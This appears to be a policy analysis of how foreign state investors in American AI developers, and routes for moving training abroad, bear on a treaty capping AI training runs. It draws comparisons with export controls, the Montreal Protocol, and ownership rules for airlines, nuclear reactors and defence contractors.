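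The court did not back down, and in February 2026 it ordered an investigation after finding valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026). By then the Chinese operations had split from the European and South-East Asian ones, and the court said the split had severely disrupted production, Just Auto reported. In July the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to create a favourable environment for the companies to settle, according to Xinhua's *China, Netherlands agree to help firms resolve Nexperia dispute* (2026).

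The companies kept suing each other. In August a court in Dongguan froze about $300 million of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, as well as Nexperia's stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia then sued Wingtech and Zhang in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

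On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop parts of its Chinese lawsuit and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says the fines for disobeying could reach €300 million. The court also let the officials it had appointed look for new investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech had called an earlier proposal from the officials "expropriation". The officials deny this and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

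China's leverage came from the Dongguan plant, not from Wingtech's shares. Beijing could have blocked exports from that plant even if a Dutch pension fund had owned Nexperia. No Gulf state is known to have a similar hold over an American developer today, though it might gain one if developers came to rely on Gulf data centres. Abu Dhabi would also have less reason to retaliate against a training cap for every developer, because the cap would leave MGX with all its shares and votes, whereas the Dutch measures took control away from a particular owner.

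The minister suspended his order in exchange for chip supplies, but the court was not a party to the diplomatic bargain and kept its measures in place. A rival government could infer that a training limit would probably survive foreign pressure better if an independent regulator or court enforced it.

### Who would lose most from a limit

Domestic owners have much more money at stake than Gulf funds. If a limit cut Anthropic's value by 40 per cent, or $720 billion, Amazon and Google would together lose about $200 billion. MGX, with perhaps 1 to 3 per cent of the shares, would lose roughly $7 billion to $22 billion.

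American owners can also fight a training limit in ways that foreigners cannot. Federal law bars foreign nationals from contributing to American election campaigns, and lobbyists for foreign governments generally have to register. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Nvidia would lose chip orders under a training limit, and voters with pension savings in index funds would see their balances fall. A senator would probably face more pressure from these domestic interests than from a fund in Abu Dhabi.

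Foreign ownership might even make a limit slightly easier to pass. If foreigners owned a fifth of the company, $144 billion of the loss would fall on people who mostly can't vote in American elections. That would make little difference to a senator worried about the $576 billion that Americans would lose.

Domestic opposition to a treaty would be formidable even without foreign help, which should give a rival government little reassurance. But that government would gain little by demanding that American developers remove their foreign shareholders, because the American shareholders, who have the most to lose, would remain.

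### Assets that the home state can freeze

Shares held in the United States also give the American government leverage over the investor state, because the president can freeze foreign property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In 1979 President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The deal that freed the hostages in January 1981 included the release of much of that money.

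The threat of freezing a foreign state's assets doesn't always work. Western governments immobilised about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Russia kept fighting in Ukraine. Investor states can also threaten to sell their assets first. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted it might sell some European government debt if Western governments confiscated the Russian reserves. The Saudi finance ministry denied making any threat. The governments decided to use only the income from the reserves to help Ukraine, but several European countries already had legal and financial objections to confiscation, so the hint may have made no difference.

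MGX's stake in Anthropic alone is probably worth between $18 billion and $54 billion. American brokers and depositories probably hold most of those shares and would have to comply if the United States froze them. Abu Dhabi therefore has a financial reason not to defy the United States over AI. Abu Dhabi also depends on American weapons and security cooperation, which probably matter more to it than the shares.

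A freeze would be far out of proportion against a fund that had only lobbied against a treaty. The threat would be more credible against an investor state that helped a developer evade the treaty. Even then, other foreign investors would wonder whether their own money was safe in the United States, and a president courting Gulf investment would be reluctant to frighten them. A rival government that thought American policy was for sale would doubt that the president would ever use this power against the Emirates.

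### What a rival government can check

A rival government can't hear a Gulf royal's private conversations with the president, but it can see whether the United States makes a promise by treaty or through an agreement the president makes alone. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which would normally require many votes from both parties. Democrats who have attacked the president's ties to the Emirates could question a treaty that appeared to favour Gulf investors. A presidential agreement would not get the same scrutiny, and a successor could abandon it more easily.

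Ratifying a treaty would not guarantee its enforcement. Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing the TikTok statute, which set a precedent for a president declining to enforce a valid law against a particular company. MGX gained a stake in the new American business, but foreign money may not explain the delays, because the app had about 170 million American users and wealthy American investors. A rival government aware of this precedent would want the president to have little discretion over enforcing a training limit and its own inspectors to be able to check compliance.

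American negotiators would have to judge Chinese promises too. Beijing, which blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, is unlikely to let a minority shareholder such as Prosperity7 dictate its AI policy. China's leaders also need less support from their legislature and companies than an American president does. They are therefore less likely to break a promise because they can't deliver on it at home, which Putnam calls involuntary defection, but fewer people could stop them from breaking it by choice.

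## Could restricted work move abroad with foreign money behind it?

Restricted work could move abroad, but owning shares in an American developer would do little to help a foreign state attract it. A large training run needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and experienced researchers, and a shareholder has no right to any of them. The bigger danger to a treaty is a rich state that stays outside it, builds its own data centres and finances its own developers. In late 2026, the Gulf states had announced far more computing power than they had in operation.

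The work could leave the home state by four routes:

| Route | What it needs | Who could block it | Does owning shares help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reincorporates abroad | Approval by its board and shareholders | Its controlling shareholders; the home state, through tax and investment law | Slightly, through votes |
| The developer trains in foreign data centres | Chips, power and often existing model weights | The home state; the host state; governments that control chip exports | Very little; owning the data centre matters more |
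| Staff or know-how pass to a new firm abroad | Experienced researchers, money and chips | The home state, in part; former employers, through trade secret law | Only if the stake brings technical information or contact with staff |
| The investor funds an unrestricted rival | Chips, power, staff and money | Governments that control chip exports; the rival's own home state | No |

### Why a new legal seat would change little

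If OpenAI moved its legal seat to Abu Dhabi but kept its staff and data centres in the United States, an American cap on training would still apply to the work done in those data centres. The company would escape only the rules that apply to what American companies do abroad, so the move would matter mainly if the training moved abroad too.

Foreign investors couldn't force a move abroad. A Delaware company generally needs approval from its board and a majority of the votes to become a foreign company, and foreign investors don't control the board at Anthropic or OpenAI. American tax law also treats a new foreign parent as American if the old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of it, which removes a common financial reason for leaving. A home government may also act against a company that has already left, as Beijing did when it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus.

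The most prominent company changing its nationality in 2026 was G42, an Emirati firm that was becoming American. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a July rule, lets two Emirati companies receive American AI chips without a licence, but they must "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply again. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) identify the two as G42 and its affiliate Core42 in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports an Emirati promise that Americans will own most of G42. Within days of the rule, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

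If G42 incorporated in the United States, Congress could regulate its work in Abu Dhabi as it regulates other American companies abroad. If Americans owned most of G42 but it was not incorporated in the United States, Congress would have less authority over that work. Negotiators should therefore care more about where G42 incorporates than about who buys its shares.

### Training in a foreign data centre

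A developer could remain an American company and train its models overseas. Congress can regulate what American companies do in other countries, but courts assume that a statute applies only within the United States unless it clearly says otherwise. A law implementing a treaty would therefore have to mention foreign training expressly to cover it.

A U.S. law capping training runs would also have to cover foreign subsidiaries, which are legally separate companies. Under a law Congress passed in 2012, an American parent faces penalties if a foreign subsidiary it owns or controls does business with Iran that the parent couldn't lawfully do itself. With a similar clause, OpenAI couldn't avoid the cap by having an Emirati subsidiary carry out the training run. Without one, the Gulf would be an obvious place to move the run, because OpenAI already has partners there.

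### What the Gulf has announced and what it has built

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (May 2025) described a 1-gigawatt data centre within a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 leads the project. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners in the first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE.

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected on 26 October, and no public report had shown them running by early December. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis and the largest in operation, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment working in September. Stargate UAE's first phase would have about a fifth of that. The comparison is rough because announced figures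 for data centres sometimes include cooling and other equipment.

Saudi Arabia has even larger plans. Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain intends to build more than 6 gigawatts and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion a gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 80 megawatts.

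Chip deliveries are a better guide than announcements. Just Security calculates that the 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips licensed for each of G42 and Humain in November 2025 would fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. Humain had received at least some chips by December, while G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size before the July 2026 rule.

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has made building harder. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Iran's armed forces later named Stargate UAE as a possible target. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the Emirates will probably spread the later phases of the campus across the country and may put some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.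 Building underground or inside mountains could also hide data centres from the satellites that treaty inspectors would probably use to look for undeclared ones.

Just Security estimates that before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the Emirates and two years in the United States. With a six-month delay, more expensive construction and war insurance, a data centre in the Emirates would probably earn less than one in the United States. Electricity may also become a limit. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). These obstacles would deter an ordinary investor more than a government that wanted a frontier model for strategic reasons.

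### How far 200 megawatts would go

Whether the Gulf could soon undermine a treaty depends largely on where the treaty sets its cap. If 35,000 chips draw 100 megawatts, the 200-megawatt first phase of Stargate UAE would hold about 70,000. In a training run, a Blackwell chip performs roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, or about 40 per cent of its theoretical peak. At that rate, 70,000 chips would perform about 7 × 10^19 operations a second, or 6 × 10^24 a day.

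| Cap on one training run | Time to reach it with 200 MW | Time to reach it with 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10^26 operations | 17 days | 3 days |
| 10^28 operations | 4.5 years | 11 months |

The FRONTIER Act uses the middle figure to decide which companies count as frontier developers. Under a cap of 10^26, one Emirati site with a fifth of Colossus 2's power could exceed the limit in less than three weeks. Under a cap of 10^28, that site would hardly matter, but the full gigawatt, once completed, could exceed the limit within a year. A lower cap may be safer at home, but many more places abroad could exceed it.

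### The American hold on chips overseas

The United States can influence AI training abroad because American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips used for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export licence. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), the Emirates won much easier access in July 2026 after years of lobbying, and no other Middle Eastern state has the same status.

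The 2025 licences came with security and reporting requirements. Under the July rule, Emirati government agencies, G42 and Core42 can receive chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that approved American companies and their subsidiaries in the Emirates, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, can do the same. The buyer and every final user must be on the approved list. MGX isn't known to be on it, but the Bureau said it intended to look favourably on applications involving MGX for chips and servers sent to the Emirates.

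In return, the Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match their purchases with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments. The United States had a good opportunity to ask for a say over large training runs in Abu Dhabi, and there is no public sign that it did.

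A second rule restored some control in November. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had confirmed in May that a company headquartered in China needs a licence to obtain these chips in any country, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires a licence for chips in any data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

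The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at a "total processing performance" of 12 million, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation, added up across all the chips. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, and they would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the work among several sites.

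The July rule doesn't exempt G42 from the November rule. Approval to receive chips without a licence doesn't lift the controls on how buyers use them. Those controls are in part 744 of the export regulations, where the Bureau also put the November rule. The November rule also covers some changes of use after delivery. G42 would need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer with chips already in Abu Dhabi.

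The November rule wouldn't stop OpenAI from training a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi, because OpenAI is headquartered in the United States, but the Commerce Department could base a broader rule on it. That rule could require a licence to use American chips in any training run above a treaty's limit, whoever carried it out and wherever the chips were. It would cover both a developer's own training abroad and training by a rival that its shareholders financed. Commerce would need grounds in national security or foreign policy, which a treaty would provide.

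The main objection is that the United States could change such a rule as easily as it made it. The July rule took effect on the 10th, four days before its formal publication, and export control law let Commerce issue it without asking for comments. Four months later, another rule moved in the opposite direction. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it. Washington could withdraw the Emirates' privileges just as fast, which gives it a strong threat. It could also exempt a favoured country overnight, and the other parties to a treaty might hear about it afterwards.

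Enforcement would also weaken over time. Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than they can tell what it is computing. Once chips have arrived in Abu Dhabi, the United States can refuse to supply more chips, repairs or software, but it can't easily take back the chips already there. The rule would have much less force over chips designed and made in China, such as Huawei's.

### Model weights and experienced staff

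Weights are much easier to move than chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection in under half an hour. A developer abroad that started with those weights could improve the model without repeating the original training run, which usually takes far more computing power than the improvements.

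American controls on moving weights abroad are weak. The Trump administration never enforced the January 2025 controls on closed models' weights, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification for weights, as Morrison Foerster notes. Commerce could still send a developer a letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. But no published rule restricts the export of weights, so other governments have no standing American control to rely on.

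A foreign shareholder would normally have no access to the weights, and CFIUS can review stakes that give access to technical information. A host state has a better opportunity to obtain the weights, because a developer that serves its models from a data centre in Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy there. Just Security warns that the July rule may make theft harder to prevent, because the United States now knows less about Emirati data centres and has less authority over them.

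Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and California, where many frontier researchers work, doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid an employee to join a competitor. A former employer can sue over stolen trade secrets, but the researcher will still know which training methods failed. New firms can also raise money quickly. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within three months, when it had about ten employees. It still needed chips, and a large budget doesn't guarantee a frontier model.

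The United States has punished its citizens for taking sensitive skills to the Emirates. In 2021 three former members of American intelligence agencies or the military agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to resolve charges over hacking work they did for an Emirati company. Prosecutors relied partly on export law, which requires a licence to provide certain defence services to foreigners. The company had recruited them with high salaries and didn't need to own shares in an American firm to do so.

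In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence, and equipment suppliers withdrew their American staff within days. The department can restrict Americans' work abroad when it supports things such as weapons of mass destruction or foreign military or intelligence services. Congress would probably have to add large training runs to that list. Even then, the law would do little about foreign researchers who gained their expertise at OpenAI or Anthropic and then returned home. A treaty should not try to stop scientists from emigrating, since banning a few kinds of work would achieve most of the benefit while restricting their freedom much less.

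The Gulf would have to recruit many of those scientists. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the Emirates' AI specialists studied in the country, compared with nearly 70 per cent in the United States. The war makes recruitment harder, but the Emirates' mostly migrant workforce shows that the country can attract skilled people. A strict cap in America would also leave some researchers looking for work they found more interesting.

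### An investor state outside the treaty

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the size of AI models, but France and the United Arab Emirates don't join. If a developer in France or the UAE then trains a model above the cap, neither country has broken a promise. The United States can stop its own companies from taking part in the training, but it can't order the French developer Mistral to obey a treaty that France hasn't joined.

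MGX would be well placed to finance the unrestricted work, since it already backs several American developers and plans a French campus with Mistral. It was also considering a multibillion-dollar deal for DayOne, a Singapore-based data centre operator, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX weighs multi-billion deal for data centre operator DayOne*. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports that MGX aims to hold more than $100 billion of assets, from chips and data centres to AI models.

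A cap on American developers would give MGX a reason to shift money to unrestricted ones. Its shares in the American companies would probably fall in value, while an unrestricted developer with a better model could win their customers. At $30 billion a gigawatt, MGX's first fund would pay for about 1.6 gigawatts of computing power if it spent all $49 billion and its managers could obtain the chips. MGX wouldn't need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic, but its shares in them wouldn't give it their staff or model weights.

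MGX's shares in American developers might discourage it from funding restricted work abroad, because the United States could freeze them and a successful rival would reduce their value. A fund with no American investments would have less to lose. A treaty partner that insisted on removing Gulf shareholders from American developers would give up some of this leverage and leave Abu Dhabi with cash to spend elsewhere.

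The Emirates could also train a model without Mistral. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B with about 4 × 10^24 operations. It depended on an American supplier, Amazon, for rented chips. Even with money and a competent national laboratory, the model was some way behind the best of its time.

That dependence is the best reason for optimism. Most of the states known to have invested in American developers are American partners that need American chips, weapons or both. The Straits Times reported that the Emirates also agreed, under the 2025 deal, to cut their AI ties with China. A state that could supply itself with chips would be much harder to persuade, and China is the most likely to manage that. If China had already joined the treaty, few states outside it could build a frontier cluster without help from a party. Negotiators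 would then need to decide how the parties should treat states that had not joined.

### The Montreal Protocol's rules for outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its negotiators faced a similar problem, because if only some countries cut production, chemical companies could build factories in the others and export the output.

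Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol made it much less attractive to move production of the controlled chemicals to countries outside the treaty. Parties had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They later banned imports of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They also had to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs, and refrain from new subsidies, credits or guarantees for equipment that would help non-parties produce them. A country that hadn't joined could avoid the trade bans if the parties found that it was complying anyway.

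Another clause let one party transfer part of its production allowance to another, provided that their combined output stayed within their combined limits. A factory could therefore move between parties without increasing the total. An AI treaty could treat data centres the same way, letting developers train in any party's territory under one limit.

The economist Scott Barrett argued that the trade rules helped make cooperation easier, because once enough countries had joined, each remaining country lost more trade by staying out than it gained from making CFCs. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, joined in 1992 and is often cited as an example. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, though trade sanctions weren't the only cause. The treaty also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes.

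For AI, the nearest equivalent of the chemical ban would be a ban on sending chips and chipmaking machines to non-parties. This should work better than most trade bans, because few companies can make either. TSMC in Taiwan produces most advanced AI chips, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, so the treaty would need both Taiwan and the Netherlands to cooperate. Taiwan can't join most treaties, but it followed the ozone rules voluntarily. An AI treaty could copy the ozone treaty's exception for places that comply without joining.

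Parties could also refuse to buy services from a model that exceeded the cap. Mistral would then lose American customers if it trained above the limit in France, and MGX would have less reason to finance it. But a ban on software or medicines designed with such a model would be hard to enforce. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced the same problem when they considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with them. They decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible.

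The comparison has other weaknesses. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and a country that produced more CFCs gained little over its rivals. A developer banned from training a frontier model has no obvious substitute, and a government might value such a model enough to accept the loss of trade, especially for military use. Smuggling would also continue. In the 1990s criminals brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States, and in 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, partly because of production in eastern China. China was a party to the treaty, so the trade rules against outsiders did not apply to it.

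Trade bans are also weak at the start, before most countries have joined the treaty. An AI treaty could avoid this by coming into force only after the main chip-producing countries had joined. The Montreal Protocol similarly required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of global consumption of the substances it controlled. But under such a condition, a single large producer could delay the AI treaty for everyone.

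### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, proposed much stricter rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft agreement, intended for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23. The lower limit on further training makes it less useful to obtain somebody else's weights.

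To prevent relocation, the draft regulates chips as well as developers. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group that hid a cluster below the threshold would make slow progress. Parties would track new chips from the factory onwards and stop supplying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties. They would also promise not to help anyone, inside or outside the agreement, do the forbidden work.

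Together these rules cover all four routes reasonably well as long as the parties control the supply of chips. A developer that moved its legal seat to Abu Dhabi would find no new chips there, and neither would its former staff or a rival backed by MGX. The shareholders' nationality makes no difference, because the limits apply to the chips and the training runs.

The agreement would impose a heavy burden. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, so the rules would affect universities and ordinary companies as well as frontier developers. The draft also restricts research that could make training much more efficient, because better methods would let a small cluster do what once required a large one. An American law limiting such research would face serious First Amendment objections. MIRI itself says that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement.

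Its most controversial provisions would let parties take "protective actions" against any country, whether or not it had joined, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These actions could begin with economic pressure but extend to sabotaging computers, seizing chips or destroying data centres. Iran's attacks on Amazon's buildings show that data centres are vulnerable, but attacking one would be hard to justify legally. A treaty can't impose duties on a country that hasn't accepted them, and the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Without that authorisation, the parties would have to argue that a training run in another country amounted to an attack or an imminent threat of one, and many governments would reject that argument.

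The threat is also hard to believe in the case of Stargate UAE, because the United States has troops near the site and American companies are partners in the project. The United States would almost certainly restrict chip exports or freeze assets long before it considered bombing the site.

The Montreal Protocol's finance clause covers only public support, but an AI treaty could extend the ban to private investors, along the lines of the American outbound investment rules. If Abu Dhabi stayed outside the treaty, the ban wouldn't bind it, but would still bind any investors from party states who had put money into MGX's fund. MGX would then have to choose between keeping their money and backing the unrestricted developer.

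## How have other industries reconciled foreign owners with treaty duties?

In other industries, governments have mostly kept their international commitments by licensing and inspecting companies. They limit foreign ownership for other reasons, such as protecting airline markets and military secrets. Uranium enrichment is the most useful model for AI, because the treaty behind Urenco, an enrichment company, binds the governments of all its owners. This suggests that bringing investor states into an AI agreement would do more good than restricting their shareholdings. Giving the US government shares in developers, which officials discussed in 2026, could make a promise of restraint less reliable.

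### Airlines and their nationality

An airline needs a foreign government's permission to fly passengers into that government's country. Governments exchange these permissions, known as traffic rights, in air services agreements, and each government chooses the airlines that will use the rights it receives. Most agreements let the other government refuse an airline, or suspend its flights, unless the state that chose it or that state's nationals have "substantial ownership and effective control" of the airline.

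Buissing (2023) explains in *The Unique Link Between an Airline and a State* that the main reason is commercial. Suppose the United States lets Dutch airlines fly to New York in return for American access to Amsterdam. If investors from a third country then bought a Dutch airline, they would gain the New York route even though their own government had given the United States nothing for it.

National laws also limit foreign ownership of airlines. The United States caps foreigners at 25 per cent of an airline's voting shares, while the European Union requires its own nationals to own more than half of an airline and to control it. A domestic majority isn't always enough. The United States initially refused to let Virgin Nigeria fly to New York because it regarded the airline, in which Virgin Atlantic held a 49 per cent stake, as British.

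American regulators also look beyond votes. In 1989 the Dutch airline KLM bought a stake in the American carrier Northwest that gave it about 57 per cent of the equity but less than 5 per cent of the votes. KLM could also nominate one of Northwest's twelve directors and advise on its finances through a special committee. KLM's share of the votes was within the 25 per cent limit, but the Department of Transportation still worried about KLM's influence, and KLM agreed to reduce its stake and turn part of it into a loan.

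Large airline groups now separate profits from votes. IAG, the Spanish-registered group behind British Airways, receives all the airline's profits, directly or through its subsidiary Iberia, but has only 49.9 per cent of the votes. A British trust holds the other 50.1 per cent, according to *Navigating Airline Nationality* (Buissing, 2024). These happen to be the same proportions as in Anthropic's general vote. British Airways is still a British airline, even though state-owned Qatar Airways owns about a quarter of IAG.

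Governments have loosened the rule in two ways. Since the 1990s the European Union has treated an airline as European if any mixture of EU nationals owns and controls it, and the United States, Canada and others have accepted this in their agreements. Instead of the ownership test, some agreements require an airline to have its "principal place of business" in the country and to be effectively supervised by the authorities there. Officials look at where the airline has its headquarters, senior staff, records and aircraft, so that inspectors can physically check its operations. A proposed international convention to waive the ownership rules has stalled because governments fear that airlines would register wherever supervision was weakest.

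An AI treaty could copy the original clause by letting each party refuse a developer's models unless the developer was owned and controlled by nationals of its home state. The leading American developers would probably meet this test. Foreigners would need just over half of Anthropic's Class A shares to have 25 per cent of the general vote. But the commercial reason for the clause, that governments care who profits from a valuable traffic right, doesn't apply to a limit on training. Such a limit is a burden, and a third country gains nothing when its investors share it.

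Refusing market access would also be a stronger threat from some countries than from others. An airline that loses its landing rights loses the route, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so a Chinese refusal would barely affect them, though a European one would hurt their business.

The principal-place-of-business test would be more useful, because it would require a developer to keep its training runs, senior researchers and records where its home state could inspect them. In 2019 the EU's highest court let Portugal require the airline TAP to keep its principal place of business there after privatisation, because TAP would otherwise have lost traffic rights under Portugal's agreements with other countries. A similar condition could discourage a developer, whoever owns it, from moving its work to a place where a treaty does not apply.

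### The reactor that France could not own

The US Atomic Energy Act is much stricter about owners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not license a commercial reactor if it has reason to believe that a foreign person, company or government owns, controls or dominates the applicant, according to its *Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination (FOCD) of Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*. A separate sentence in the Act bars any licence that would be "inimical" to national defence or public safety, even for American applicants.

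The best-known licence refusal was for Calvert Cliffs 3, a planned reactor in Maryland. UniStar, a joint venture between the American company Constellation and the French utility EDF, applied to build it in 2007. World Nuclear News' *Ownership issues block Unistar licence* reports that Constellation left in late 2010 because the cost of a federal loan guarantee had made the project uneconomic for it. EDF, which was 85 per cent owned by the French state, then became UniStar's sole owner.

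UniStar proposed to protect the reactor from French control by giving a committee of American directors the exclusive right to decide matters that the law required Americans to control. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Granting Summary Disposition of Contention 1)* (2012) held that no such plan could succeed while a foreign company owned all of the applicant. Congress had written "owned, controlled, or dominated", so ownership alone had to be disqualifying at some level, or the word "owned" would have had no effect. The board set no lower threshold, and noted that the Commission had approved mergers that left foreigners with 9.9 and 2.5 per cent of a plant.

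The board said it would end the case if UniStar didn't find an American partner within 60 days. In March 2013 the commissioners let the refusal stand. They had never before upheld the denial of a commercial reactor licence, according to a statement in Common Dreams (2013) that criticised the project.

The ownership ban blocked the reactor's licence, but it may not have been the main obstacle to the project. UniStar told the board that weak electricity markets had made it harder to find a partner, and the same markets would have made the reactor a poor investment for a wholly American-owned company. The law firm K&L Gates (2026), however, blames the ban for the end of the project.

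Congress relaxed the ban in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) lists 37 countries whose governments, companies and citizens are now exempt: India and 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Turkey is an OECD member but doesn't qualify because its defence procurement agency was under American sanctions when the act passed. Every applicant must still pass the national security and safety test.

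The rule took effect on 7 July 2026, after Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff reviewed ten sets of public comments and found nothing that required them to reconsider it. EDF could now apply for the licence it failed to get in 2012. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* supports the change and argues that the old ban held back foreign investment in American nuclear power. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the Commission's staff had earlier drafted guidance that might have accepted majority foreign ownership if the foreign owner had no effective control. The Commission never adopted that guidance.

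Of the known foreign investors in American AI developers, SoftBank would qualify under the same list because Japan belongs to the OECD, but MGX (the Emirates), QIA (Qatar), Humain (Saudi Arabia), GIC (Singapore) and TSMC (Taiwan) would not, because their home countries are not members. None of these investors controls a developer, however, so the old ban would probably not have stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from getting a licence.

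A flat ban on foreign owners could do more damage elsewhere. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. If Britain licensed frontier training and refused foreign-owned applicants, it would have to exclude the most capable laboratory in the country. The laboratory would presumably move its training to the United States, which would defeat the purpose of Britain's promise to its treaty partners.

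International nuclear rules don't depend on bans on foreign ownership. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 requires each party to ensure that reactor licence holders meet their safety responsibilities, but it doesn't limit who may own a licence holder. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be a licence to train models above an agreed size, which inspectors could suspend. Countries could also ban foreign ownership, but they wouldn't have to.

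### Foreign-owned defence contractors

American defence rules let foreigners own sensitive companies outright, but restrict what those owners can see and decide. The rules exist to protect secrets and don't implement any particular treaty. A company must disclose any foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) before it can obtain the facility clearance required for access to classified information.

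The disclosure form covers much more than control. A company must report any foreigner who owns 5 per cent or more of any class of its shares, and any foreign right to appoint directors. It must also report foreign debts, and whether it gets at least 5 per cent of its revenue from a single foreign source. The information on debts and revenue would be useful for AI, because a Gulf government may have more influence as a lender or customer than as a shareholder.

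The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then decides what protection is necessary:

| Foreign owner's position | Usual arrangement | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake, no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The company formally excludes the owner from classified information |
| Board seat but no effective control | Security control agreement | Cleared American directors oversee security |
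| Effective control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a place on the board, but independent American directors outnumber its representatives |
| Effective control, where the government wants the owner kept further away | Proxy agreement | American citizens vote the owner's shares, and the owner keeps the profits |

Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner can usually still refuse a sale or merger of the company but has no say in ordinary business. A special security agreement leaves the owner more involved, so the company may need further government approval to access the most sensitive information. Since 2020, Congress has waived that approval for certain companies with owners in closely allied countries, including Britain.

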